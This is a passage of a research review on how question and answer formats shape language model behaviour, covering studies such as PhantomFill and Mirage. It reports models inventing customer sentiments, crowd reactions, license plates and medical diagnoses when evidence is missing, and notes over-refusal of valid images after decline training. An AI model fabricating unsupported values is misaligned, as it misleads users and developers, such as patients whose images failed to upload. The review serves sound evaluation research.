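Changing the type of question alters the task more than changing its punctuation does, because the model has to give a different kind of answer. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice items as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. They excluded items that made sense only with their list of options, and wrote three versions of each question in every format. A model counted as solving a question in a given format if it got at least two of the three versions right.

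Models often solved an item in one format and failed it in another. GLM4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, solved only 12% of the items in all four formats. Human reviewers judged that about 92% of a sample of the rewritten questions preserved the intended answer, so faulty rewriting may explain some of the failures but is unlikely to explain most of them.

To measure consistency, the researchers divided the share of items a model solved in all four formats by the share it solved in at least one. They intended this to leave out items the model couldn't answer, but lucky guesses can let some of them in. A model that guessed at random would solve half of the true-or-false items by the two-out-of-three rule, and about 16% of the multiple-choice items if each had four options. It would therefore solve about 58% of items in at least one format, and almost none in all four. Some of the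 inconsistency must come from lucky guesses in the formats with few possible answers.

Training GLM4-9B on all four versions of each item raised the share it solved in every format from 12.08% to 19.61% and improved the consistency ratio by 35%. Those two figures imply that the model also solved about 20% more items in at least one format, so it became better at the questions as well as more consistent. Extra multiple-choice training did little to improve consistency. Rewriting only about 30% of the training items in the other formats often gave most of the benefit.

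Seleznyov and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They trained models on varied punctuation and spacing, which raised accuracy but significantly reduced the spread in only one of eight models. Training on varied formats therefore doesn't reliably remove every kind of format sensitivity. The two studies used different data and measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show that one kind is easier to train away.

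### Layout can change which option a model chooses

The studies so far mostly count right answers, but a change of layout can also alter a decision that has no right answer. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, gave models 24 everyday organizational choices between a more cautious and a less cautious option, such as whether to have a text proofread again before publishing it. Some of the questions came after an invented report about other organizations' failures or successes, which contained no information about the case at hand. Reports of failure generally made models more cautious, and reports of success made them less so.

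The researchers also varied the position of a short instruction telling the model to answer only with A or B. They left it out, put it at the end of the question, or put it in a higher-priority message where developers write standing instructions. In each case, they compared choices with and without the report, so any direct effect of the instruction's position on caution cancels out. The table averages their results for five open models over labels written with and without parentheses.

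| Position of the "answer only" instruction | Shift toward caution after a report of failures | Shift away from caution after a report of successes |
|---|---|---|
| No such instruction | 9.3 points | 18.1 points |
| In the question | 20.2 points | 22.5 points |
| In the higher-priority message | 12.7 points | 24.1 points |

Moving the instruction out of the question reduced the influence of the irrelevant failure reports on the decision by about 7.5 points (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 10.1), even though the instruction contains nothing about the decision. The influence of the success reports didn't fall in the same way, so developers can't treat the higher-priority message as general protection against irrelevant text.

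Unreadable answers can't explain this result, because the software allowed the models to produce only "(A)" or "(B)". Models told to answer with a plain A or B therefore still had to use parentheses, but the reduction appears with both ways of writing the labels. Three newer commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.7, also shifted in the expected directions in every format, although the size of the effect varied.

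In another experiment, no single position for instructions was clearly best for every model. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write essays while following up to 160 rules. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance rate by 6.6 percentage points, lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7, and had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5's.

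### What answerable questions leave out

Unlike other layout studies, Eliav's second experiment appears to measure fabrication. He generated an encyclopedia of an invented world with 8,780 named star systems, guilds and creatures, so that no model could have learned about them in training. He gave models parts of it as Markdown, plain text, prose or tables, in lengths from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some questions asked for facts in the text, some contained a false premise, and some asked for facts missing from it.

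None of the 5,760 answers to questions about absent facts was a fabrication, which is good evidence that these models can refrain from fabricating under a wide range of conditions. The layout of the reference text therefore made no measurable difference to fabrication. Eliav changed how the facts were laid out in the prompt but left models able to reply that they had insufficient information, so the experiment didn't test the effect of the answer's format. Its result is compatible with Usman's finding that required fields greatly increase fabrication.

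The scoring also counted any refusal to answer an absent-fact question as correct, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score on those questions. This may have raised Claude Haiku's score on long texts, since it refused none of the false-premise questions at 2,000 tokens but 90% of them at 128,000. Refusals can't explain the whole result, though, because Haiku also invented nothing at 2,000 tokens, when it was still answering.

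Eliav's study is a partial exception, because layout affected whether the model abstained even when the answer was in the text. With 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 87% of factual questions correctly from plain text and 67% from Markdown. Three-quarters of its errors with Markdown were replies that the information was insufficient, which an ordinary accuracy score would not distinguish from wrong answers.

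Most of the other designs can't detect that boundary. Probability ranking covers only the permitted answers, so a model can't abstain even if it would have written "I don't know" if it could answer freely.

A small spread also does not rule out fabrication. A model could pick the right answer in every layout when there is one, but still invent a value for a required field when it has no evidence, or choose from a list of options that are all wrong.

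## Experiments that remove the evidence and vary the form of the answer

PhantomFill, Usman's experiment from July 2026, is the most direct comparison of answer formats for unanswerable questions. It tested thirteen models on the same questions in three answer formats.

### The PhantomFill design

The main test uses 40 social media posts on topics such as health, city policy and parenting. Each post comes with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of the replies. The model has to describe how people reacted.

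In the prose format, the model writes two to four sentences and can say that it hasn't seen any replies. The second format is a JSON schema with an escape option in every field, either "insufficient_evidence" or null. The third is a JSON schema with no escape options. It requires an overall sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative quotation. In the main experiment, the prompt asked for JSON but no software enforced it, so a model could still refuse by replying in prose.

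A second set of inputs is 20 customer support tickets. Each includes details such as the priority, the length of the call and the number of earlier contacts, but in place of the customer's words there is only a note that nobody transcribed the call. The schema has fields for the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a quotation.

Both sets have a control version that contains the evidence. The control posts come with three replies that agree with each other, and the control tickets include the transcript. A model that always abstained would therefore do badly on the controls. The four commercial models that Usman tested on tickets filled in every required field correctly when they had the transcript, so their refusals on the other tickets were a response to missing evidence.

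A program scores the JSON by checking whether the unanswerable fields contain specific values. Prose needs a judge, so Usman used another language model to score it. A second judge from a different model family agreed with it 93% of the time, and it flagged no fabrication in the control posts.

Any specific claim about the missing replies or the missing call counts as fabrication. This strict rule makes scoring simple, but it treats weak inferences as inventions. Likes are some evidence of approval, and a customer who has already made contact three times about a high-priority problem may well be annoyed. When GPT-5.5 labels such a customer "frustrated", the label is a guess based on weak evidence. It is still misleading in a database, where nobody can tell that it didn't come from the customer's own words. A made-up quotation is a clearer case of fabrication, since no ticket number or call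 length could support it.

### Results by model

The table shows how often each model fabricated on the social media posts, as a percentage of trials. Each rate comes from 40 trials, except the two JSON results for Opus 4.8, which come from 53. The last column gives the change in percentage points from prose to required fields. Three models with identical results share a row.

| Model | Prose | Schema with escape options | Schema with required fields | Change |
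|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 | +98 |
| Gemma4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 | +35 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 | +13 |
| Gemma4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 | +12 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 | +8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 | +5 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 | +2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 | −8 |
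| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 | −55 |

GPT-5.5 fabricated once in 40 trials when it answered in prose, never when it had the escape options, and every time when the fields were required. On the support tickets, the corresponding rates were 0%, 0% and 100%.

Claude Haiku 4.5 did the opposite. It invented reactions in 55% of prose trials, but when given required fields to fill in, it refused all 40 times and explained why in prose. Opus 4.8 refused 39 times out of 53. These refusals are honest, but a program that expects JSON would treat them as errors, a problem Usman calls the "refusal tax". Unlike an invented value, an error at least alerts the developer that something is wrong.

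The three Claude models did not fabricate on the tickets in any format. Sonnet 4.6, which invented a crowd's opinions in 90% of trials with required fields, refused to invent a customer's opinions in all 20 trials. Opus sometimes answered with valid JSON of its own design, containing a status of "insufficient data" and a reason. Usman recommends this kind of reply as a target for training because a program could recognize it.

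### Does the form cause the fabrication?

Usman claims that the form itself causes hallucination. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is strong because the input and question stayed the same, and the 95% confidence intervals for prose (0% to 13%) and required fields (91% to 100%) are far apart.

Switching from prose to required fields also means, though, that the answer has to be JSON and contain more items, and that the model has no permitted way to abstain. JSON alone can affect content. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, asked models questions with many equally good answers, such as picking a color. Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in ordinary chat but always did when the prompt asked for JSON. No software enforced the format in that study either.

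The schema with escape options helps to separate these causes. It also asks for JSON and several fields, yet GPT-5.5 never fabricated with it, so JSON and the extra fields can't explain the jump to 100%. Besides letting a model report missing evidence, an option such as "insufficient_evidence" may also remind it to check for evidence. But in Usman's test of an explicit instruction, GPT-5.5 still fabricated in all ten trials when the system prompt told it not to infer sentiment and to state when it had no reaction data. A reminder was therefore not enough without a permitted value for "unknown".

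Results from the other twelve models give the claim much less support. Eight of the nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, already fabricated in 82% to 100% of prose trials. The average rate across all thirteen models rose from 75% in prose to 85% with required fields, but only from 81% to 84% without GPT-5.5. The only other large increase was in Gemma4 e4B, from 65% to 100%, which was smaller than Haiku's 55-point fall.

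These averages don't show that required fields are harmless. A model that fabricates in every prose trial can't fabricate more often when fields are required, so its results can't reveal any harm from them. For most of the small models, the experiment shows only that they describe reactions they haven't seen, whatever format the prompt asks for. The evidence for a large change from honesty to fabrication comes mainly from GPT-5.5, in two sets of made-up documents.

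### Which fields a model invents

Usman scored each required field separately in GPT-5.5's answers on the support tickets. The model invented a sentiment label 20 out of 20 times and complaints 3 times. It never invented a quotation, and instead wrote in that field that none was available.

This is good evidence that the type of field matters, because the same model produced all three entries in the same reply. Unlike a closed list, a text field can hold a disclaimer. The result also contradicts the paper's abstract, which says that GPT-5.5 quotes customers whose words it was never given.

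Usman treats lists with a minimum number of entries like closed lists of labels, as formats that leave no room for a disclaimer. The ticket results don't support this grouping, since GPT-5.5 avoided fabricating in 17 of the 20 complaint lists. Each entry is text, so the model can write that no complaints are available, although a minimum count may still encourage it to add entries.

The advice for developers is to check every required field that has a closed list of values and add an escape option to any list that lacks one. Usman suggests that software could automate this check.

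### Whether models use an escape option

Adding an escape option takes one line in a schema, but models don't always use it. GPT-5.5 used it every time and Opus 4.8 nearly every time. Sonnet 4.6 fabricated answers in 90% of trials even when the option was available, and Haiku 4.5 did so in 58%.

According to the abstract, all nine open-weight models ignore the escape options, but Gemma4 26B is an exception. It fabricated in 60% of trials when the schema included escape options, compared with 88% in prose. The confidence intervals for the two rates only just meet, at 74%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Gemma4 e4B showed the opposite pattern, fabricating in 92% of trials with escape options and 65% in prose. Even within one model family, then, a schema with escape options can reduce or increase fabrication relative to prose.

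Usman also ran the two schemas with constrained decoding, so that five open-weight models could produce only valid JSON. With required fields, the models fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials. The setup almost guaranteed this result, because every permitted sentiment label was a fabrication.

The version with escape options is more informative. The five models could have chosen "insufficient_evidence" or null, but they fabricated in every trial. None of them used these options for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. Two of the models used them a total of 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy.

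Usman takes this pattern as evidence that the models avoid the option when using it would mean giving no answer. A simpler explanation is the order of the fields. In the typical output he describes, the model has already invented a positive sentiment, three themes and a quotation by the time it reaches the controversy field. It is then continuing a text that includes those entries, which establish the sentiment but may leave open whether anybody disagreed. Shuffling the fields would test this. Usman's experiment also excluded the most interesting models, those that fabricate less often in prose. All five models tested had fabricated in at least 82% of prose trials, so a schema could not have increased the rate much.

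When Usman told models not to infer sentiment, Phi-4's fabrication rate with required fields fell from 100% to 0%, because it entered null everywhere even though the schema didn't allow it. So Phi-4 could recognize missing evidence, at least when the prompt drew attention to it. The instruction had no effect on GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or either Gemma4 model.

In prose, the same kind of instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%, so Usman concludes that the schema overrides the instruction. But the prose figures come from an earlier version of the task, and the test with required fields had only ten trials per model. Ten fabrications in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. A proper comparison would test the same instruction in all three formats with the same posts.

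*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) found much lower rates in two open-weight models on a related task. The models had to use a table to decide whether exactly one of five candidates met certain conditions, and reply in an exact JSON format that allowed null. One relevant entry was missing from the table. The prompt explained that a missing entry meant "unknown", not "false", and let the model look it up with one request. Qwen3-32B made an unsupported claim in 33 of 512 replies and Gemma 4 31B in none.

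In this task, access to the missing fact prevented far more fabrication than the null option, which let the models leave the answer blank. Gemma looked up the missing entry all 512 times, and Qwen did so 469 times. Qwen answered without looking 39 times, and in 33 of those it still named a candidate. When Bronder continued those 33 conversations, Qwen always kept its answer if the response contained no useful information and always withdrew it if the response contained evidence against the candidate. A real system can offer access to the missing fact only if that fact exists somewhere.

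How developers score extraction also affects whether an escape option is worth using. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON 99.97% of the time but got every value right in only 48.6% of its responses, so checking the format reveals little about the content. Two other benchmarks, both named *ExtractBench* (2026), score blanks explicitly. The one published in February separates values that a model leaves out from values it invents where the correct entry is null. The one published in July gives credit for a correct null and penalizes an invented value. Usman says that no existing benchmark measures honesty under pressure from a format. These two come fairly close, but PhantomFill usefully adds a comparison of several answer formats for the same input.

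### Why models might put the schema first

Usman suggests that developers train models to treat a schema as a hard rule and abstention as a softer preference. When the two conflict, a model would follow the schema unless training had prepared it for the conflict. This would explain why GPT-5.5 is honest when it can answer in prose or choose an escape option, but fabricates when the schema gives it no way to abstain.

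The explanation is plausible but untested, since none of the experiments changed how a model was trained. It also doesn't cover the small models that fabricate in prose, where no schema conflicts with abstention. Sonnet 4.6 is harder to explain, because if it simply ranked schemas above abstention, it should have filled in the form for the support tickets as readily as the one for the social media posts. Usman suggests that it learned in training to treat inventing an individual's words as harmful, but describing a crowd as summarizing. He also points out that the ticket schema requires a verbatim quotation, which makes the missing evidence more obvious.

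His claim that resistance comes from training, not size, rests on the three Claude models. Haiku, the smallest, refuses to fill in the required fields, Sonnet fills them in, and Opus mostly refuses. These results rule out a simple rule that bigger models resist more, but they don't show what in the models' training made the difference. A direct test would train copies of one open-weight model on different mixes of examples, some including forms that can't be completed honestly, and compare how the copies handle new forms.

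The experiment has other limits. It comes from a single-author preprint. A generator produced the documents from templates, so 40 similar posts provide less independent evidence than 40 unrelated ones. Usman reached GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through the companies' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. He argues that these instructions could only make the effect look smaller, but they could also make it look larger by telling a model to follow output formats exactly.

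No independent replication appears to have been published by early October 2026. The most useful one would use real documents with naturally missing details, access the models without extra software, and include several models that are honest when answering in prose. GPT-5.5's result shows that a form can make a model fabricate an answer when it would otherwise abstain, but not how many models do this.

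### Tool calls with a missing argument

A tool call is a request that a model writes to another program, such as a flight-booking system. Its arguments are the values the program needs, and a schema usually marks some of them as required. If a user asks for a flight to Rome without giving a date, the model can ask for one or make one up. An invented date matters more in a tool call than in a description because the program may act on it.

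Whether an argument in a function call counts as unsupported depends on how much a model may infer. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) used a strict rule in 109 simulated conversations between users and assistants. The language model judging the function calls had to mark an argument as hallucinated unless the conversation stated it explicitly. Even a correct airport code counted as hallucinated if the user had named only the city.

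By this standard, 72.4% of the arguments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet were valid, the best result of any model, compared with 36.3% of those from Claude 3 Haiku. But the reference calls, which people had written, scored only 83.1%. Since those calls are supposed to be correct, most of the other 17% must be reasonable inferences or the judge's mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was therefore about 11 points below people, which is a fairer measure of its shortfall than the 28 points between its score and 100%. The large gap between the two Claude models is harder to explain this way, but part of it may come from values that a user would have accepted.

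Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, came closer to a controlled experiment. They took 600 successful tool-using runs per model and altered the inputs, for example by deleting a value from the user's request. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced tool-call arguments that departed from the task in 58.2% of cases when the first value was deleted, and in 58.8% when the last value was deleted.

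Changing only the style of the labels in a tool's output, which removes no information, still produced deviations in about 19% of cases, so the missing value probably accounts for about 40 of the 58 points. The measure also differs from fabrication as defined here, because it compares the new argument with the original one and counts a correct guess of the deleted value as a success. The model is also old, and newer models may be better at asking for missing information.

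More recent evidence suggests that models still vary widely. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) tested assistants that explain a medical prediction system. On 34 requests that lacked a required argument, six models scored between 0.50 and 0.91. One version of Gemma was good at avoiding tool calls it shouldn't make, but worse at carrying over values that the user had given earlier. Another version of Gemma and Google's Gemini more often chose the most likely interpretation of an ambiguous request, which helped when the conversation supported that choice but otherwise hurt their performance. A developer who tries to prevent all invented arguments may end up with an assistant that keeps asking for information the user has already given.

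The software around a model can shift this balance too. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran existing tests of tool use in a single shared setup. On requests that no available tool suited, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 93.7% in the original setup to 77.7% in the shared one, while Qwen3-30B-A3B's score stayed almost the same. The two setups differed in their instructions, their tool formats and much else, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. Still, a model's score on missing or unsuitable tools depends partly on the software used to test it.

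### Multiple-choice questions with no correct option

A list of options has the same effect as a closed field in a schema because it signals which answers are acceptable. Researchers can make a multiple-choice question unanswerable by deleting the correct option, so that any option the model picks is unsupported. The model may still have learned the correct answer, so a wrong pick doesn't necessarily come from missing knowledge.

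Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, used this design with 1,118 mathematics questions. Models could reason before answering and reply "ABSTAIN". The prompt offered 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The researchers looked at the questions each model had answered correctly in all three runs when the right option was present, to separate not knowing the answer from failing to reject the listed options.

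Even on those questions, GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 10.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 19.4%. Both had answered more than 96% of the original questions correctly. A model may have solved some of these questions by eliminating the implausible options, without working out the answer independently. That would explain some of the failures even if the model had no tendency to fill a slot. Asking the same questions with no options would show how many each model could solve independently.

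The wording of the permission to abstain made a large difference. The table gives the percentage of wrong choices on questions that each model had previously solved.

| Model | Scoring rule only | "If you are unsure" | "If none is correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.4 | 20.8 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |
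| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7 | 22.8 | 13.6 |

All three versions offered "ABSTAIN" as an answer. Telling the model that all the other options might be wrong reduced wrong choices by 8 to 30 points compared with giving only the scoring rule. Telling it to abstain if unsure helped much less, and sometimes seemed to make things worse. A model that has just solved a problem may not be unsure, even though its answer isn't on the list. An option to abstain seems to work better when the prompt states the actual reason for using it.

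Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 points had almost no effect, with no model's rate of wrong choices moving by more than 1.5 percentage points. This result is relevant to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state penalties in the prompt, but it isn't a severe test of it. With 4 points for a correct answer and a deduction of 1 for a wrong one, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. The threshold is about 11% with the smallest penalty and 33% with the largest, so none of the rules requires much confidence. The prompts in this comparison also already told the model to abstain if no option was correct, so the penalty could add little.

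Some questions still have a correct option after the labeled answer is deleted. In one item, a zoo has 15 toucans and 60 parrots, and the labeled ratio is 1:4. Deleting that option leaves 15:60, which is also correct. Kim and Jung left out 119 of the original 1,237 questions because of problems like this or errors in the labels. With those questions included, GPT-5's rate of wrong choices on solved questions would have been 13.5% instead of 10.2%.

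In medicine, models choose invalid options far more often. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models on two sets of medical exam questions, half of them without the correct option. The models answered in JSON and could enter null instead of a letter. They still chose a letter for 53% to 82% of the unanswerable questions.

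GPT-5.4 did so in 64% of cases in one set and 68% in the other. Its successor GPT-5.5 used the escape option every time in Usman's experiment, so the difference probably comes more from the task than from the model. It is easier to notice that a post has no replies than that a list of four diagnoses is missing the right one. Many medical questions also ask for the best or most likely answer. When the best treatment is removed from the list, the second best may be a reasonable choice, so some of these picks are less clearly wrong than a false solution to an equation.

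Telling the models to abstain unless they were highly confident lowered the average rate of answering unanswerable questions from about 70% to 48%. Four of the five models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the answerable questions. Grok 3's rate fell the most, from 75% to 29% in one set, but it also lost more accuracy than the others.

Models are also less likely to choose "none of the above" when the wrong options are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) gave models lists without a correct choice and added "none of the above". The models selected it for 93% to 100% of lists of random choices, but for only 7% to 37% of lists from a dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases. A developer who tests an escape option only against absurd alternatives could therefore miss that models usually don't choose it when the alternatives are realistic.

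### Questionnaires that force an opinion

Researchers often give language models political questionnaires written for people. A popular one, the Political Compass Test, has 62 statements and four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". As *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, it has no neutral answer. A model that would otherwise discuss both sides has to agree or disagree.

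No fact could make the answer "agree" correct, so these studies need a different definition of unsupported content. An answer is unsupported if it presents a position that appears in the model's answers only because the format requires one. Researchers can look for this by comparing forced answers with open ones, or by adding a neutral option.

Röttger and colleagues drew attention to the first comparison in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). According to *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), they found that models forced to answer on the Political Compass Test's four-point scale gave substantively different answers from models that could reply freely. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues later found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) that the prompt's phrasing also changed the scores significantly, which led them to doubt that the test measures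 political bias in models.

Forced answers can make models look more different than they are. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) collected 156,000 responses to the Political Compass Test from six models and compared both the positions the models chose and the arguments in their open text. The arguments were more alike across models than the positions were. For instance, two models might both write that a tax has benefits and costs, but when they have to choose, one might agree with the tax and the other disagree.

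Offering a neutral option measures more directly how often the format produces a position. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two things they preferred. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of answers were neutral. A questionnaire without those options would have recorded all of these neutral answers as preferences.

But a neutral answer doesn't prove that a model has no leaning, since developers may have trained it to avoid taking sides. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added a neutral option to tests of social bias and found that the option rarely shifted the models' preferences by more than 5 percentage points. The models used the option, but their definite answers leaned much as they had before.

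The two findings are compatible. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 60% of forced answers. With a neutral option, it might choose A 30% of the time, B 20% and neither 50%. The ratio of A to B is the same, so forcing a choice loses little information about which way the model leans, but it greatly overstates how often the model would take a position.

Neutral options also have problems. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* allowed models to refuse but left out a middle category, citing research that people choose the middle of a scale both when they moderately agree and when they can't decide. Other studies have used open answers. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) used software to identify the position taken in free text, and *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used both a five-point scale and open answers, partly because models may tend to agree with any statement they see. Open answers avoid that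 problem, but a person or another model then has to decide which position a balanced paragraph expresses.

Researchers also disagree about the direction of the effect. *GYROval* (2026) reviews three studies with different results. One found that models' choices looked close to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. Another found that measured cultural leanings became stronger when the models could answer freely, and a third found fairly consistent answers in both formats. The studies used different models and questions, so forced choice may well strengthen some apparent opinions and weaken others.

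## Experiments that ask about something missing or invented

Researchers can ask a model "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" without attaching an X-ray. The question then has a false premise, but the model is free to point that out. Such tests show whether the wording of a question can produce a fabrication even when the answer's format allows the model to abstain.

### Images that nobody attached

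For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford wrote 200 open-ended questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, circuit diagrams and license plates. They sent the questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the companies' APIs, with no images and no other instructions. They call a reply a mirage if it describes an image without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing.

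Across the categories, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas license plate, "BYR 3342", and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, both with textbook details.

The 60% figure depends on how the researchers scored replies. They had GPT-5 check each reply for any mention of a missing image or any sign of uncertainty, and counted every reply with neither as a mirage. This could overstate the rate, because a model that declined to give medical advice for safety reasons could count as having described an X-ray. It could also understate the rate, because an invented description with a single hedge would not count. Still, the examples clearly show that many of the descriptions were fabricated.

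Evaluators often add an instruction such as "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data". With that instruction, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The instruction is meant to keep the model to the evidence, but it also falsely implies that there is some. The line "Number of attachments: 1" had a similar effect. Models produced mirages less often in ordinary chat apps than through the developer interfaces, but adding that line raised the rates in the apps to similar levels.

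The researchers also studied what kinds of diagnosis a model invents. They queried Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of medical image, including skin moles, brain scans and electrocardiograms, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

This prompt pushed the model harder toward an answer than the 200 questions did, because it stated that one image was attached and gave the final diagnosis its own marked slot. The skew toward disease may also reflect the request, since people who ask for a diagnosis of "my skin mole" often have a reason to worry. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that the skew also arises because images tend to enter training data when they show something noteworthy.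 Whatever the cause, an invented diagnosis is dangerous to a patient whose photo failed to upload.

Mirage answers can also be correct. Four models answered questions from six standard image and video benchmarks without the images, and they kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, and 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks. The prompts for the multiple-choice tests told the models that they must select exactly one answer, so these scores don't show how often they would have abstained if allowed.

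These scores also include lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with four options, GPT-5.1 scored about 48% without images and 76% with them, keeping 63% of its accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%. Subtracting that from both scores leaves 23 points out of 51, or 45%. Asadi and colleagues stress that every model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. For GPT-5.1 on this benchmark, this is no longer true after subtracting chance, since the 23 points left are fewer than the 28 that images added.

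Even 45% is high for a test of vision, and much of it must come from clues in the questions. To test how much such clues can help, the researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The large models didn't have this special training, so they may use different clues. But when they answered without an image, they often described an image that would justify the answer instead of mentioning any clue, and a grader who sees only a correct option can't tell that this evidence is invented.

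### When the prompt admits that the image is missing

The comparison most relevant to prompt format tested GPT-5.1 on three of these benchmarks without images. One version of the prompt still instructed the model to answer from the image. The other added that the image "has been removed for this question" and instructed the model to take its best guess and give a reason. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt stated that the image was missing. Among the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, its score fell in 23, rose in five and stayed the same in two.

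Asadi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models answer in two modes. They suggest that when the prompt makes clear that the model is guessing, it answers cautiously from the text and general likelihoods. When the question implies an image, they suggest, the model behaves as though it had one, and inventing a plausible scene lets it use associations and hidden patterns in the question that it would otherwise not use.

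The results fit this account, but they also fit simpler ones, because the added sentences changed several things at once. Asking a model to guess may lead it to put less work into a problem, whether or not an image is missing. The added sentences also contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to use the image, and this may have led to more objections or unreadable replies. Telling the model that the image is missing without asking for a guess, and separately asking for a guess without giving a reason, would help separate these explanations.

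Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the two modes from scores and did not observe the mechanism. *Mirage Probes*, a follow-up, looks for signs of mirage answers in models' internal activity, which can provide more direct evidence about the mechanism than scores.

Whatever the cause, implying that an image exists gets more right answers from GPT-5.1 but also makes it more likely to present guesses as observations. Developers who choose prompts by benchmark score would therefore choose the prompt that conceals that the image is missing.

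### Filtering bad inputs and training models to decline

An image can also be present but useless, for example when a system sends a blank file or another patient's scan. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, on questions paired with four kinds of image: the right image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from a different field, and a plain black image.

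The reported mirage rates of 57.3% to 75.0% are shares of all inputs, including the quarter with the right image. A model that answered every question would therefore score 75%. As a share of unsuitable inputs, the range is 76% to 100%, and the weakest models are at or near the maximum. These figures aren't comparable with the Stanford study's 60%, because these inputs always included an image.

Miah and colleagues propose a filter that uses a separate image-recognition model to compare each part of the image with the question before the main model's answer reaches the user. On its own, the filter let through 10% of the unsuitable inputs. It correctly sorted 83.5% of inputs into related, unrelated and blank, so it may also block some valid images.

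Ahmed and colleagues trained the models themselves to decline. They argue that ordinary training gives a model little reason to look at the image when the question already gives away the answer. In training, a model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts the right answers. The best possible model that ignores images does worse than the best model that uses them by

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H is the average uncertainty about the answer A, given the question Q and, in the second term, the image V as well. If most questions about bananas ask for the color and the answer is nearly always "yellow", both terms are close to zero, and so is the difference. Training data also rarely pair a question with a missing or mismatched image, so nothing teaches the model what to write in that case. The researchers suppose that it then answers as if it had the most likely image for the question.

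The TIDE method first trains the part of the model that processes images to match questions with the right pictures. It then shows the model each question with its correct image and with three unsuitable ones, for which the target reply is to decline to answer. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs.

| Input | Reply | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
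| Blank image | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different field | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same field | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | Wrongly declined | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Across 15 training runs on ten models, the overall mirage rate on unsuitable images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The true rates are probably lower both before and after training, because human reviewers agreed with the automated judge on only about 60% of the mirages it identified.

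The share of valid images wrongly refused varied a great deal by chance. Across the four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it ranged from 3.5% to 25%. Two runs of InternVL3-8B differed only in their random starting point, yet one refused 6% of valid images and the other 44%. A developer would have to check each trained copy for over-refusal before using it.

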